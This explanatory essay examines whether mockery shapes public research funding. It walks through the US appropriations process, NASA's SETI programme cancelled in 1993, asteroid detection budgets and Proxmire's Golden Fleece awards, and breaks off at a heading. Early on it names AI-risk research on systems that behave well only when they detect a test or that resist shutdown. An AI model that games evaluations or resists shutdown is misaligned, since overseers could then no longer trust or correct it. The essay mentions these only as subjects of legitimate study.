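# Public ridicule and public funding for research on long-term AI risk

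## How research gets public money and where mockery can affect it

Ridiculing publicly funded research means presenting a study or programme as laughable instead of arguing against its methods, cost or aims. American politicians have done this for at least half a century. From 1975 to 1988, Senator William Proxmire gave a mock prize, the Golden Fleece Award, for federal spending he thought wasteful. Some targets of mockery lost their public funding, including a NASA search for radio signals from alien civilisations, which Congress ended in 1993. Others kept their funding, and a few eventually received more.

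Research on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) seems easy to ridicule, because many people know its subject mainly from films and its results may take years to matter. Governments still pay for some work on AI risk, in the United States partly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the standards agency NIST. How vulnerable this funding is to mockery depends a good deal on the process it goes through, because different people can stop it at different steps, some in public and some in private.

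### Research on systems that do not exist yet

Research on long-term AI risk concerns severe harms from AI systems more capable than today's, and its value may not be clear for years. Examples include work on how to build a system that can plan better than its operators but will still let them correct it or switch it off, and on how to tell whether a system behaves well only when it detects signs of a test.

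In 2015 researchers argued about both questions mostly on paper, with imagined machines. Today developers and government institutes test existing models for changes in behaviour under observation, and researchers have also run shutdown experiments on them. Researchers can still only speculate about whether methods that work on present models will work on much stronger ones. A joke about killer robots therefore suits a proposal about machines that nobody has built better than it suits research on a measured fault in a product that people use at work.

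### One dollar, from request to grant

The President requested about $181.4 billion for research and development for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, is a likely source of such money for a university team that wants to test whether AI models conceal what they can do.

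| Step | Who can stop the dollar | How publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Agency leaders, the White House budget office, the President | Private bargaining, then a public document |
| Authorization | The committees that write programme laws; either chamber | On the record, though a law can also lapse without a vote |
| Appropriation, in committee | The subcommittee chair; a majority of members | Public drafts and votes, often without a stated reason for an omission |
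| Appropriation, on the floor | A majority of the House or Senate | Speeches and votes in full view |
| Final text and signature | Negotiators from both chambers; the President | Mostly private talks, then a public law |
| Release of the money | The White House budget office; agency leaders | Technical records that few people read |
| Review and award | NSF staff and, at some agencies, political appointees | The applicant hears of a refusal; the public usually does not |
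| After the award | The agency | A notice to the university, which may publicise it |

The President's budget request is only a proposal. The President wanted to cut NSF's budget by 57% for 2026, according to a speech by Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, quoted in Insight Into Academia's *Congress Pushes Back on Trump's Science Cuts, Offering Stability for University Research*. Congress cut it by 3.4% (APS News, 2026).

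An authorization is a law that creates a programme or sets a ceiling on its funding. It provides no money, and Congress need not fund what it has authorized, as Saturno and Lynch explain in *The Appropriations Process* (2023), a guide from Congress's research service. But a programme's funding is more vulnerable without an authorization, because House members can formally object to it. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*, unauthorized items sometimes drop out of a bill when the House first considers it.

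The money comes from an appropriation, a law that usually covers one year. A subcommittee chair normally writes the first draft, and the subcommittee and then the full committee amend it and vote. These bills provide money by account, and most of NSF's research money sits in a single account, so the bill contains no line for a particular study that a legislator could strike out. A named programme with its own budget line is easier to target. A legislator who dislikes a particular study can still shrink the whole account or attach a clause that bans spending on the subject. The committee can also put a warning in the report that accompanies the bill. Such reports do not normally bind an agency, but Saturno and Lynch observe that agencies tend to heed them.

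Mockery probably has the most effect during floor debate, when the whole chamber considers the bill. Members can then propose changes, called floor amendments, often with little notice. Surprise amendments have become harder in the House. Traditionally, any member could offer an amendment to most spending bills and speak for five minutes. McNellis (2021), in *Changes in the House of Representatives' Initial Consideration of Regular Appropriations Measures*, counts 7 bills out of 13 under such open rules for fiscal years 2014 and 2015, and none for 2016 to 2021. From 2017 the House Rules Committee chose in advance which amendments members could offer. Debate on each usually lasts ten minutes, controlled by the sponsor and one opponent, which is enough time to ridicule a project but leaves very little to explain what the research is for. The Senate has no equivalent committee to screen amendments,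 although they must be germane and senators can limit them by unanimous agreement.

The two chambers then have to agree on one text, and they often start with very different proposals. McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reports that, for 2027, House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF while the Republican-led Senate committee proposed a modest increase. Negotiations can therefore undo a cut that was popular in one chamber, or an effort to prevent one.

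Once the law is in force, the executive generally may not spend less than Congress provided, but it can be slow to release the money. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, releases money to agencies in portions, a step called apportionment, and has 30 days by law to do so. The *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) by Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes these practices, counts 164 late cases among appropriations for fiscal 2026. Agencies can also hold money back. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that NSF withheld $1.4 billion over a year, about a fifth of its main research budget. Neither figure is evidence of ridicule, but both show that money can be held up after Congress has voted for it, without a debate in which anyone has to defend the delay.

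If the money reaches NSF, at least three outside experts review most proposals, according to the agency, but they only advise. A programme officer makes a recommendation, a division director approves it, and only a grants officer can commit the money. A proposal on an odd-sounding topic can fail at this stage without a politician's involvement. Review committees give novel or high-risk proposals lower scores, according to Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, whom Zhang quotes in *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* (2025).

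The same article describes an August 2025 executive order that requires political appointees or their designees to approve new grants and forbids agencies from treating peer review as binding. The order also requires most grants to include terms that let agencies end them at their convenience. Vergano's *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (2026) reports that OMB proposed government-wide rules to the same effect in May 2026. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee the change was necessary because fewer grants now aim at groundbreaking ideas. Thousands of scientists objected to the change.

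Congress then paused the rule, but only until 11 December 2026, in a stopgap spending law that the House passed by 370 votes to 48, according to Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process* (2026). For now, NSF has dropped its plan to follow the proposal, according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026). Ngun's *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (2026), written for an advocacy group that opposes political pre-review, reports that other agencies have already begun it. Under such review, an official who finds a title absurd can stop a grant before anyone outside the agency has heard of it.

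### Ridicule and the objections that come with it

Suppose NSF pays for a study of whether AI systems resist shutdown. A senator who says that Washington is paying professors to hide from the Terminator is ridiculing the study. Another senator who calls it shameful to spend the money while veterans sleep on the street is expressing moral outrage. An ideological objection might be that the study is a pretext for regulating private companies. Someone trying to cut the deficit may have nothing against the study but want every account cut by 5%. A computer scientist who complains that the experiments rely on toy tasks is making a scientific criticism, even if the complaint is rude.

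A rough way to tell these objections apart is to imagine the same study under a dull title. The deficit cutter and the computer scientist would object just as strongly. The joke would lose most of its force, because it depends on the giggle factor, the ease with which people can make a subject sound silly whatever its scientific merit. Ideological objections are harder to place, because a word can also trigger them, even when nobody finds the subject funny. Zhang reports that Jesus Soriano, an NSF programme officer and union president, said in 2025 that staff had to flag proposals containing words such as "woman" or "climate".

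Real attacks mix all of these elements. A speaker may open with a joke to get attention and close with the deficit to give a respectable reason for a cut. A mocking remark before a cut therefore doesn't show that ridicule helped cause it.

The results vary as much as the motives, and six terms cover them:

- Cancelled: public money for the grant or programme ends.
- Restricted: the money continues at a lower level, or with a banned subject or an extra approval.
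- Renamed or moved: the work goes on under another title or in another agency.
- Self-censored: researchers change their wording, topics or careers to avoid political attack.
- Unharmed: neither the budget nor the work shows an effect.
- Strengthened: the programme ends up with more money or a firmer legal basis.

A single programme can pass through several of these, and they are not strictly in order of severity. Cancelling one small grant may do less damage than a scare that leads fifty researchers to drop a subject. The scare is also much harder to detect, because there is no record of the proposals that researchers decided not to write.

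### Did the joke cause the cut?

Timing is the easiest thing to check when judging whether mockery led to a programme losing its funding. The mockery has to come before the decision, and the programme should not already have been heading for closure. The next thing to check is the reasons that decision-makers gave in speeches, committee reports or termination letters. These deserve some suspicion, because a politician who ended a programme for sounding silly has good reason to cite the deficit instead. Comparable programmes that escaped mockery provide better evidence. If they kept their money, general budget cuts are a poor explanation. Even then, a researcher has to consider other explanations, such as a change of party control, a cost overrun or a bad scientific review.

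In one week of September 1993, while considering an $87 billion spending bill, senators voted 59 to 40 against cancelling the space station and 53 to 47 against cancelling a new rocket motor, according to AIP's *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993). They ended the search for alien signals. The station had $1.946 billion in the bill and the search $12.3 million, less than a hundredth as much, so a wish to save money alone does not explain the choice. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of ridicule, because a large project brings contractors and jobs, and therefore defenders in Congress, which a small one lacks. More generally, anyone looking for a programme to mock has good reason to pick one with few supporters, and such programmes are easier to cut anyway.

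Ridicule can seem more likely to end research programmes than it is, because people remember the cases where it worked and forget the ones where it failed. This is a selection effect. Suppose politicians mock 200 programmes and Congress cancels 10 of them. Journalists and historians write about 9 of the 10, since a cancellation makes a story, but about only 10 of the 190 survivors. A reader of their work finds 19 cases, 9 of them cancelled, and concludes that ridicule ends programmes about 47% of the time, when the true share is 5%.

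Even a 5% cancellation rate among mocked programmes, or 10 out of 200, would overstate the effect of ridicule if Congress also cancels 4% of similar programmes that nobody mocked. About 8 of the 10 would then have been cancelled anyway, so ridicule would account for roughly 2 of the 200.

The written record can also understate the harm from mockery. Suppose that researchers at 30 of the 190 surviving programmes quietly gave up the mocked subject. A count of cancellations would list all 30 programmes as unharmed, and the only way to find them would be to ask the researchers.

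## Two NASA programmes: the search for alien signals and the search for dangerous asteroids

NASA has run two small programmes on subjects that most people know from films. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) used radio telescopes to look for signals from alien civilisations. Politicians mocked it on and off for 15 years, and Congress ended it in 1993. The other programme looks for asteroids that could hit the Earth. People joked about it too, but politicians do not seem to have used the jokes against its budget in the same way, and its funding grew about fortyfold between 2009 and 2019. Since one agency ran both, comparing them should give some idea of what protects a programme that is easy to laugh at.

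### SETI before the 1993 vote

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison pointed out that microwaves cross the galaxy at the speed of light and that cosmic dust does not absorb them. A civilisation could therefore send a signal very far with little power if it used a narrow band of frequencies. Natural sources spread their energy over a wider band, so a very narrow signal would be worth checking. The astronomer Frank Drake listened for such signals from two nearby stars in 1960 and found only a secret military radar.

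The fullest political history of NASA's role in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is a chapter by the historian Stephen Garber in Vakoch's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2014), published by NASA. NASA's first serious study, in 1971, proposed a thousand radio dishes at a cost of $10 billion. Nobody took up the proposal, and Garber thinks it left people with the false impression that SETI had to be done on an enormous scale or not at all. Smaller design studies began in 1975. Garber's appendix lists the budget by fiscal year, which starts in October of the previous calendar year.

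| Fiscal year | Budget ($ thousand) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1975, 1976, 1977 | 140; 310; 400 | Design studies |
| 1978 | 130 | Golden Fleece Award |
| 1979, 1980 | 300; 500 | Congress refuses $2 million for a full programme in 1979 |
| 1981 | 1,895 | Proxmire's amendment removes the next year's money |
| 1982 | 0 | Carl Sagan persuades Proxmire to drop his opposition |
| 1983, 1984, 1985 | 1,800; 1,500; 1,505 | Funding resumes |
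| 1986, 1987, 1988 | 1,574; 2,175; 2,403 | NASA headquarters formally endorses the programme in 1988 |
| 1989, 1990 | 2,260; 4,233 | NASA starts to build the equipment |
| 1991 | 11,500 | Large increase, in spite of attacks in the House |
| 1992 | 12,250 | More attacks; NASA renames and moves the programme |
| 1993 | 12,000 | The search begins, and Congress ends it within a year |

These figures add up to $56.9 million. John Billingham, who led the programme at NASA, gives a total of just under $78 million in another chapter of the same book. The book does not explain the difference.

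Senator Proxmire gave SETI a Golden Fleece in 1978. The award probably did not cause the drop to $130,000 in that year's budget, because fiscal 1978 had begun before he gave it. It is more likely to have affected the decision on the following year. NASA had requested $2 million for 1979 to start a five-year, $20 million programme. According to *Let's Get SETI Through Congress*, an editorial in *Cosmic Search*, a magazine for SETI supporters, the President's science adviser, the White House budget office and the authorization committees of both chambers had all approved the request. Both appropriations committees then removed the money entirely. The editorial attributed the cut to pressure to reduce spending, which makes any new programme tempting to refuse. That pressure and the award are both plausible explanations, and the timing is consistent with either.

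NASA carried on with smaller sums, and by 1981 SETI was receiving nearly as much as Congress had refused it for 1979. Some people regarded this as a trick. *NASA Flimflams Congress*, an article in the magazine Reason, quotes a statement that a SETI programme had "come into existence" in fiscal 1980. A legislator could reasonably object to this way of funding SETI without thinking the subject ridiculous. However, Garber writes that Senator Proxmire considered the search foolish and unlikely to yield results. In 1981 Proxmire sponsored an amendment that eliminated SETI's funding for 1982.

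The astronomer Carl Sagan then went to see Proxmire. Sagan argued that a signal from another civilisation would prove that a society can survive its "technological adolescence", the period when it has weapons capable of destroying it but little experience of living with them. Proxmire thought this important and agreed not to oppose SETI again, and Congress restored the money for 1983. In the year of the funding gap, *Science* also printed a petition that Sagan had organised, whose 70 signatories included Stephen Jay Gould and Linus Pauling. It is hard to say how much the petition added, but Proxmire, the most famous mocker of publicly funded research, changed his mind after hearing SETI's purpose explained in terms he cared about.

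For several years afterwards SETI received around $2 million a year and had little trouble. The attacks resumed in 1990, when the White House asked for $12 million for NASA to begin a real search. Congressman Ronald Machtley said that the country could not spend money on "curiosity" while it had a deficit. His colleague Silvio Conte saw no reason to spend millions looking for aliens when a supermarket tabloid with reports of them cost 75 cents. Despite the ridicule, Congress provided $11.5 million, which was 96% of the request and nearly three times the previous year's budget. It was the largest increase SETI ever received.

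In April 1992 Congressman John Duncan persuaded the House to remove a proposed $13.5 million for SETI from an authorization bill. Veggeberg reports in *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* that Duncan cited an Associated Press description of the programme as a search for space aliens and called it a "ridiculous luxury" at a time of financial trouble. Congressional staff told Veggeberg that members attacked SETI because it was an easy way to get their names in print. If they were right, some of the mockery had little to do with SETI itself and would have been aimed at another programme if one had been easier to ridicule.

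Duncan's victory did not cut off the programme's funding, because an authorization does not provide money. The science committees of both chambers and the House Appropriations Committee also tried to end the programme that year. The Senate subcommittee that funded NASA saved the programme, partly through the efforts of Jake Garn, a senator who had flown on the Space Shuttle and who spoke of his religious convictions about life elsewhere. Garn left the Senate in January 1993.

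NASA meanwhile tried to make the programme look more ordinary. It changed the name from the Microwave Observing Project to the High-Resolution Microwave Survey, and moved the work from the Life Sciences Division to the Solar System Exploration Division, where it became part of a scheme called Towards Other Planetary Systems. Opponents went on talking about Martians. Some planetary scientists did not welcome a project that brought no extra money in a tight year, and some did not want to be tainted by its political problems.

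The search started on 12 October 1992, 500 years after Columbus reached the Americas. It was to last ten years and cost $100 million. The radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico listened to selected nearby stars, and a dish at Goldstone in California began a survey of the whole sky. Billingham told his audience that the new systems would do more within minutes than all earlier searches combined. According to a book extract on the website of the broadcaster KQED, he also announced "the next age of discovery". The programme had been given a more modest name, but this rather grand opening probably made it more visible at a time when it needed to avoid attention.

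### The vote of 22 September 1993

Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada offered his amendment at the last minute, during the Senate's debate on the bill that funded NASA. Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the bill, spoke against the amendment, as did Phil Gramm, the subcommittee's senior Republican, and Jay Rockefeller. The programme still lost badly, which is unusual for one supported by the subcommittee's leaders from both parties.

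SETI seems to have lost by 77 votes to 23. AIP reported two days after the vote that the count on terminating SETI was "23-77", which, read literally, means that the amendment failed. But the U.S. Senate's list of roll calls shows that vote 276 was on a motion to table Bryan's amendment. Tabling kills an amendment, so a senator who wanted to keep SETI would vote yes, and the Senate rejected the motion. The list does not give the number of votes on each side, but AIP seems to have put the votes for tabling first throughout its report. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 275* shows that the 53 to 47 vote on the new rocket motor was also a vote to table, with 53 in favour, and AIP (1993) later explained that the 59 to 40 vote on the space station was too.

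So 23 senators almost certainly voted to protect SETI and 77 voted not to. The next roll call in the list concerns a different amendment, so the Senate must have adopted Bryan's without a second recorded vote. Negotiators from the two chambers accepted the decision and left $1 million to close the programme down.

SETI's $12.3 million was about 0.014% of the $87 billion bill. The federal deficit that year was about $255 billion, some 20,000 times SETI's budget. The Senate then passed the whole bill by 91 votes to 9, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 281*. Even if all nine opponents of the bill had also voted against SETI, at least 68 senators voted against SETI and then for the bill.

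The sum shows that ending SETI could not noticeably reduce the deficit, but Bryan and his supporters may still have sincerely wanted to reduce it, since programmes with little support are the easiest to cut. Billingham recalls that Bryan based his case on the deficit and said that the same money would build 150 houses in Nevada. That works out at $82,000 a house, so his arithmetic was reasonable. The full search would have cost $100 million over ten years, which sounds more substantial.

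On 23 September, the day after the SETI vote, the Senate refused to table another of Bryan's amendments, which would have stopped the government from supporting the price of wool and mohair. Bryan seems to have been looking for spending he could present as absurd, rather than objecting only to the search for aliens. A sincere wish to cut waste could explain this, and so could a wish for publicity.

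The official descriptions of the amendments, however, differ in the purpose they give. Those of Senator Dale Bumpers's proposals to cut the space station and end the rocket motor both give deficit reduction as the purpose, while that of Bryan's mentions only a ban on spending on the search. Bryan's aim may therefore have been to ban the subject rather than to save money, but the evidence is weak because a one-line description leaves out nearly everything a senator said.

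Bryan's best-known jokes do not show whether ridicule influenced the vote, because they seem to have come after it. Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018) places his remarks about the "Great Martian Chase", and about not having bagged "a single little green fellow", after Congress had approved the bill. His line about the end of the "Martian-hunting season" comes from a press release that announced the result. Newspapers joked about it too, and The Independent opened its report by telling ET not to bother phoning. Such remarks helped people remember the story, but if ridicule did influence the vote, it was more likely through what members of Congress had been saying since 1978.

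### What happened to the projects nobody laughed at

The Senate's debate over the rocket motor, held the evening before the SETI vote, makes a useful contrast. NASA wanted the motor so that the Space Shuttle could lift heavier loads. Senator Frank Lautenberg complained that its expected cost had risen from $1.67 billion to $3.25 billion in four years, while its schedule had slipped by more than two and a half years (Congressional Record, 1993). He added that a panel set up under the previous administration had found no need for it, and that the old motor had worked well on more than 25 launches.

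Senator Trent Lott of Mississippi, where NASA was building the plant, replied that three heads of NASA had asked for the motor. He said the government had already spent $1.5 billion and the project was two-thirds complete, so stopping would cost more than continuing. He also mentioned 16,000 jobs, 2,000 of them in his own area. Both men argued about cost, need and performance, using numbers that anyone could check.

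With that support, the motor survived in the Senate by six votes, but the reprieve was temporary. Voteview's summary of the bill describes a provision that allows NASA to spend money on the motor only for shutting it down. The law that ended the tiny search for alien signals, which many people found funny, therefore also ended a programme of 16,000 jobs that nobody laughed at. At about the same time, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a multibillion-dollar physics machine. Garber notes that it was mismanaged and that physicists disagreed about it.

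These cases weaken the claim that ridicule finished SETI, because they show that a project could lose its funding in the autumn of 1993 without being laughable. They do not refute the claim, because the motor and the collider had serious defects that critics could name. The motor's price, for example, had doubled. SETI was well managed and cheap by Garber's account, so its opponents may have succeeded through ridicule instead.

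### Garber's explanation

Garber lists several reasons for the closure without ranking them, starting with the programme's small budget. SETI received less than 0.1% of NASA's money, and its staff were proud of building much of their own equipment. The programme therefore had few contractors, no large aerospace company to lobby for it, and hardly any jobs in congressional districts. The fate of the rocket motor suggests that contractors and jobs are not enough by themselves, though they did win the motor a majority in the Senate.

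Garber's next reason is the deficit. The new Clinton administration and Congress were both looking for programmes that would be easy to cut. NASA was also in a weak position. Its space station had survived in the House by a single vote that June, astronauts had not yet corrected the faulty mirror in its Hubble telescope, and it had just spent much effort on the station and the motor. The head of NASA, Daniel Goldin, publicly supported SETI, but Garber doubts he could push very hard for it. Linda Billings, who had worked for the programme as a contractor, thought its managers were partly at fault because they did not realise how much else congressional staff had to deal with, and so did too little to keep in touch with possible allies.

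Another weakness was that neither biologists nor astronomers fully adopted SETI, which used radio astronomy to study a biological question. One official at the National Academy of Sciences told Garber that the average radio astronomer saw it as a distraction. But scientific bodies had not rejected it. The Academy had called SETI worthwhile in 1982, and a panel of radio astronomers recommended in 1991 that universities do more of it. The Academy's main astronomy survey of 1991 found the search very exciting but warned that its "speculative nature" called for especially careful peer review, a warning that critics quoted.

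There was a respectable case against SETI, and it did not depend on jokes. Drake had proposed an equation for the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here R* is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp the fraction of them with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fractions of those planets on which life appears, becomes intelligent and develops the means to communicate. L is how long a civilisation sends signals. Drake himself estimated that there were about 10,000 such civilisations, but critics observed that scientists had hard data for only one of the seven factors. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought most of the steps improbable and later called the search hopeless. The physicist James Trefil and the astronomer Robert Rood put the chance of any other intelligent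 life in the galaxy at 3%.

Yet Trefil and Rood both thought the search was worth doing, one for its technical by-products and the other as an intellectual adventure. Sagan told Mayr that nobody could settle the matter by argument and that someone had to look. A senator could fairly have replied that looking was worth less than $12 million a year, whatever the odds. SETI's supporters would then have had a chance to answer an argument about the search's value.

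The search had also produced no early result, and by its nature it could not promise one. By August 1993 it had observed nearby stars for 200 hours and begun a survey of the sky. A few signals had looked interesting at first, but none had lasted. Jill Tarter, the project scientist, told Garber that she was in the unenviable position of asking Congress for more money on the basis of previous "failures". The survey was only in the first year of ten and had covered a small fraction of the sky, but even President Clinton's science adviser, John Gibbons, said after the closure that a signal would probably have turned up by then if there had been anything obvious to find.

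Finally, Tarter said that she and her colleagues had tried for more than a year to arrange a meeting between Bryan himself and NASA's head of space science. His office called at the last minute, when nobody from NASA was available. The programme's manager, Gary Coulter, said that every opponent he had known who listened to the case for SETI had moved at least to a neutral position. Coulter may be right, but Bryan did not listen, so we can't know whether he would have reacted like Proxmire.

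Garber's account of Bryan relies largely on people who had worked on SETI, whom Garber contacted in 1997, four years after they lost. They had reason to think Bryan had fought unfairly. The main source from the other side is Kevin Kelly, a former Senate staff member, who considered SETI a very narrow project supported only by the elite group working on it. Kelly also doubted that ground-based astronomy was NASA's job. Both objections are debatable but serious, and they suggest that at least some people in the Senate had ordinary reasons for not defending the programme.

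Garber treats the giggle factor as one cause among these, and his evidence supports this. SETI had been easy to laugh at since 1978, so ridicule alone does not explain why Congress tripled its funding in 1991 and removed it in 1993. By 1993, the pressure to cut spending had grown, Garn had left, and SETI had gained an opponent determined to force a vote. The giggle factor could still have been essential. A programme of the same size that was harder to ridicule might never have attracted Bryan's attention, and senators might have found it harder to vote against the leaders of their own subcommittee.

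### What remained of SETI at NASA

Billingham needed six months to wind up the contracts and disband the team, and NASA closed the programme in March 1994. Private donors paid for part of the search to continue.

The subject seems to have stayed awkward for NASA long after the vote. A Scientific American opinion piece, *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*, says that the agency had no SETI programmes and did not invite proposals for them, and attributes this to the 1993 law. But a ban in a one-year spending bill would not normally bind an agency for decades, so NASA's own caution is a likelier reason. By 2014 Garber had found a few grants to individual SETI researchers but no significant attempt to bring back a dedicated programme.

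Astrobiology, a neighbouring field, fared very differently. NASA started a formal astrobiology programme in 1996 and an Astrobiology Institute in 1998, which eventually included more than 700 scientists. Astrobiologists study how life begins and how to recognise it on other worlds, and most of them are interested in microbes or other life without technology. The discovery of planets around other stars helped the field, as did a meteorite from Mars that some scientists believed contained fossils. The SETI Institute, a private body that had worked for NASA, separated its astrobiology from its signal searches, and Garber suspects that it may have done so partly to protect the astrobiology. Public funding for research on life elsewhere therefore recovered within a few years, except for the signal searches that people had ridiculed.

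Attitudes have softened since then. Nextgov reported in 2018 that Congress was encouraging NASA to return to the search. A short history by NASA describes the agency as still very much interested in "technosignatures", a newer word for signs of alien technology. However, this interest is a much smaller commitment than a ten-year programme with its own budget.

### Asteroids: a legal duty without money

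Asteroid detection has a giggle factor too. People who warn of an impact risk being compared to Chicken Little, and in 1998 two Hollywood films showed astronauts trying to blow up a comet and an asteroid. But the effect of ridicule on public funding is hard to trace. The programme was so small for so long that a politician looking for savings would have found almost nothing to cut, and it seems never to have faced a public campaign like those of Proxmire and Bryan.

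In July 1994, four months after NASA closed its SETI programme, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. Telescopes worldwide recorded the collisions, which left dark marks as large as the Earth. Newspapers carried the pictures, showing people who had associated cosmic impacts with the age of the dinosaurs that they still happen. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The collisions probably made the danger easier to discuss without embarrassment, but they did not bring much money. The search for asteroids was still receiving only $3.3 million in 2008.

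In 2005 Congress went further and passed a law requiring NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020. The law did not specify any funding. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) reports that the work continued for five years on less than $4 million a year, which was less than the travel budget for staff at NASA's headquarters. The money paid for time on ground-based telescopes, which have difficulty detecting such faint objects. By January 2019 astronomers had found only about 40% of the estimated total, and NASA could no longer meet the deadline.

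SETI received $12 million in its last full year. Fifteen years later, NASA was spending less than a third as much, before adjusting for inflation, on finding objects that could destroy a city, although the law now required it to look for them. Ridicule was not necessary to keep the asteroid programme's funding low, because Congress had required the search without providing the money to carry it out, and NASA gave its other projects priority.

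Dreier's figures, in millions of dollars, show how this changed. DART, in the last column, is the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, a spacecraft NASA built to crash into an asteroid and change its path.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Actual budget | Part for DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
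| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 |
| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | 98.0 |

### Why the asteroid budget grew

Dreier, head of space policy at the Planetary Society, observes that the arguments for finding asteroids were no better in 2019 than in 2005. Everyone already knew that a large impact would be bad. He therefore looks for a political explanation and finds most of it in NASA's plans for astronauts.

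In 2010 the Obama administration made the first large request for asteroid detection, seeking five times as much money in the 2011 budget. A report by the National Research Council had just set out what more money could achieve. At about the same time, the administration was abandoning a plan to return to the Moon, which was late and over budget, and considering a visit to an asteroid instead. Its budget request described asteroids as possible "destinations and resources" for exploration. Congress provided only part of the increase at first, but provided the full $20 million a year later.

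The next increase followed the same pattern. For 2014 NASA proposed a mission to catch a small asteroid and tow it into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could study it. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, so it asked to double the detection budget to $40 million. The White House abandoned the towing mission in 2017. Spending on asteroid observations fell from $43.9 million to $35 million the following year, then rose to $59 million in 2019. The detection programme had evidently gained enough support to continue without the mission that had helped justify its larger budget.

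The Chelyabinsk meteor exploded over Russia in February 2013 and injured more than a thousand people. Dreier thinks it is unlikely to have caused the 2014 increase, because the White House had already settled the request by then. Congress had not yet voted on the request, so the explosion may have made Congress more willing to approve it. But Congress also gave exactly what the President had requested in 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2016, so there is no sign that it treated 2014 differently.

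Congress put money into DART for 2017 and 2018, before NASA formally proposed the mission in its request for 2019. Dreier attributes this to local interests. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland was finishing a probe to the Sun and had no other planetary mission to manage, so it needed DART. Between 2015 and 2019 the asteroid programme's annual budget rose by $117 million, and DART accounted for $98 million of that, or 84%.

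For most of the decade, the initiative for raising the asteroid budget came from the President rather than Congress. From 2010 to 2019, the President's requests totalled $446 million and the actual budgets $478 million. Congress added money in four of those years, provided well below the request in 2011, and otherwise funded the President's request.

Dreier's explanation is limited because he infers motives from the timing of the increases and the wording of budget documents, and he describes the link with human spaceflight as his belief. The Research Council's report appeared at the same time as the first change of plan for astronauts, so the figures cannot show which mattered more. His employer also campaigns for spending on planetary science, although an advocate would have had more reason to say that Congress had listened to the science than to credit a laboratory that was short of work.

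In fiscal 2018 NASA promoted its near-Earth object observations programme to a major budget line and began to call it "Planetary Defense". By then the budget had grown from under $4 million to $60 million under the duller old name. The new name may have helped since, but it cannot explain the earlier growth.

The House proposed $160 million for the programme for 2020. NASA then projected that the budget would fall to about $100 million by 2023 as spending on DART ended, but its projections left out the full cost of a new space telescope for finding asteroids. NASA expected the telescope to meet the target from the 2005 law 15 years sooner than ground-based instruments could. DART hit its target asteroid in September 2022 and measurably shortened the asteroid's orbit, which gave the programme a result that anyone could understand.

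### What two cases can show

These two cases are enough to rule out some simple claims, because each claim needs only one counterexample. Ridicule does not reliably end a programme, since SETI survived several rounds of it and grew during one of them. A harmless name does not reliably protect a programme, since Bryan's amendment identified SETI by its new name and 77 senators still declined to save it. A legal duty does not guarantee money, since the asteroid programme had such a duty for five years without getting the money for it.

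Comparing the two programmes cannot show how much difference ridicule made, because they differed in too many other ways. Asteroid hunters could report a growing catalogue of objects every year, while SETI had detected no signals. An asteroid can kill people, so a politician who laughs at the search takes a risk that Bryan did not take in mocking SETI. The asteroid programme also became useful to NASA's plans for astronauts and later to a laboratory in Maryland, whereas SETI served no purpose beyond its own search. The asteroid programme's growth began in 2010, under a different President and Congress from those of 1993. Any one of these differences might explain the opposite outcomes even if people had ridiculed both programmes equally, which they probably did not.

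SETI's own history is somewhat better evidence than the contrast with asteroid detection, because the subject and the jokes stayed much the same while the funding changed. It suggests that a ridiculed programme depends heavily on a few people. Proxmire blocked SETI's funding in 1981 and let it resume after Sagan spoke to him. Garn helped save the programme in 1992, and Bryan ended it a year later. But the pattern rests on a handful of decisions, and Congress made each of them under different financial pressure. The selection effect applies here too, since people still write about SETI because its defeat was memorable, and about asteroid detection because its budget grew so much.

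## Mocked grants and a forecasting market cancelled in a day

Senator Proxmire gave roughly 160 Golden Fleece awards, including the one to SETI in 1978. The others are an obvious place to look for evidence of whether ridicule often ended publicly funded research. They include a few well-documented cases and one that led to a famous lawsuit, but there is surprisingly little information about money.

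Proxmire started the award in March 1975. He had recently exposed cost overruns on the C-5A, a military transport plane, and learned how much publicity helped. According to Kasparek (2019), in an excerpt from the biography *Proxmire*, the senator's staff investigated a case each month, often after a tip from someone inside an agency, and Proxmire then rewrote the press release to make it funnier.

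### Love and clenched jaws

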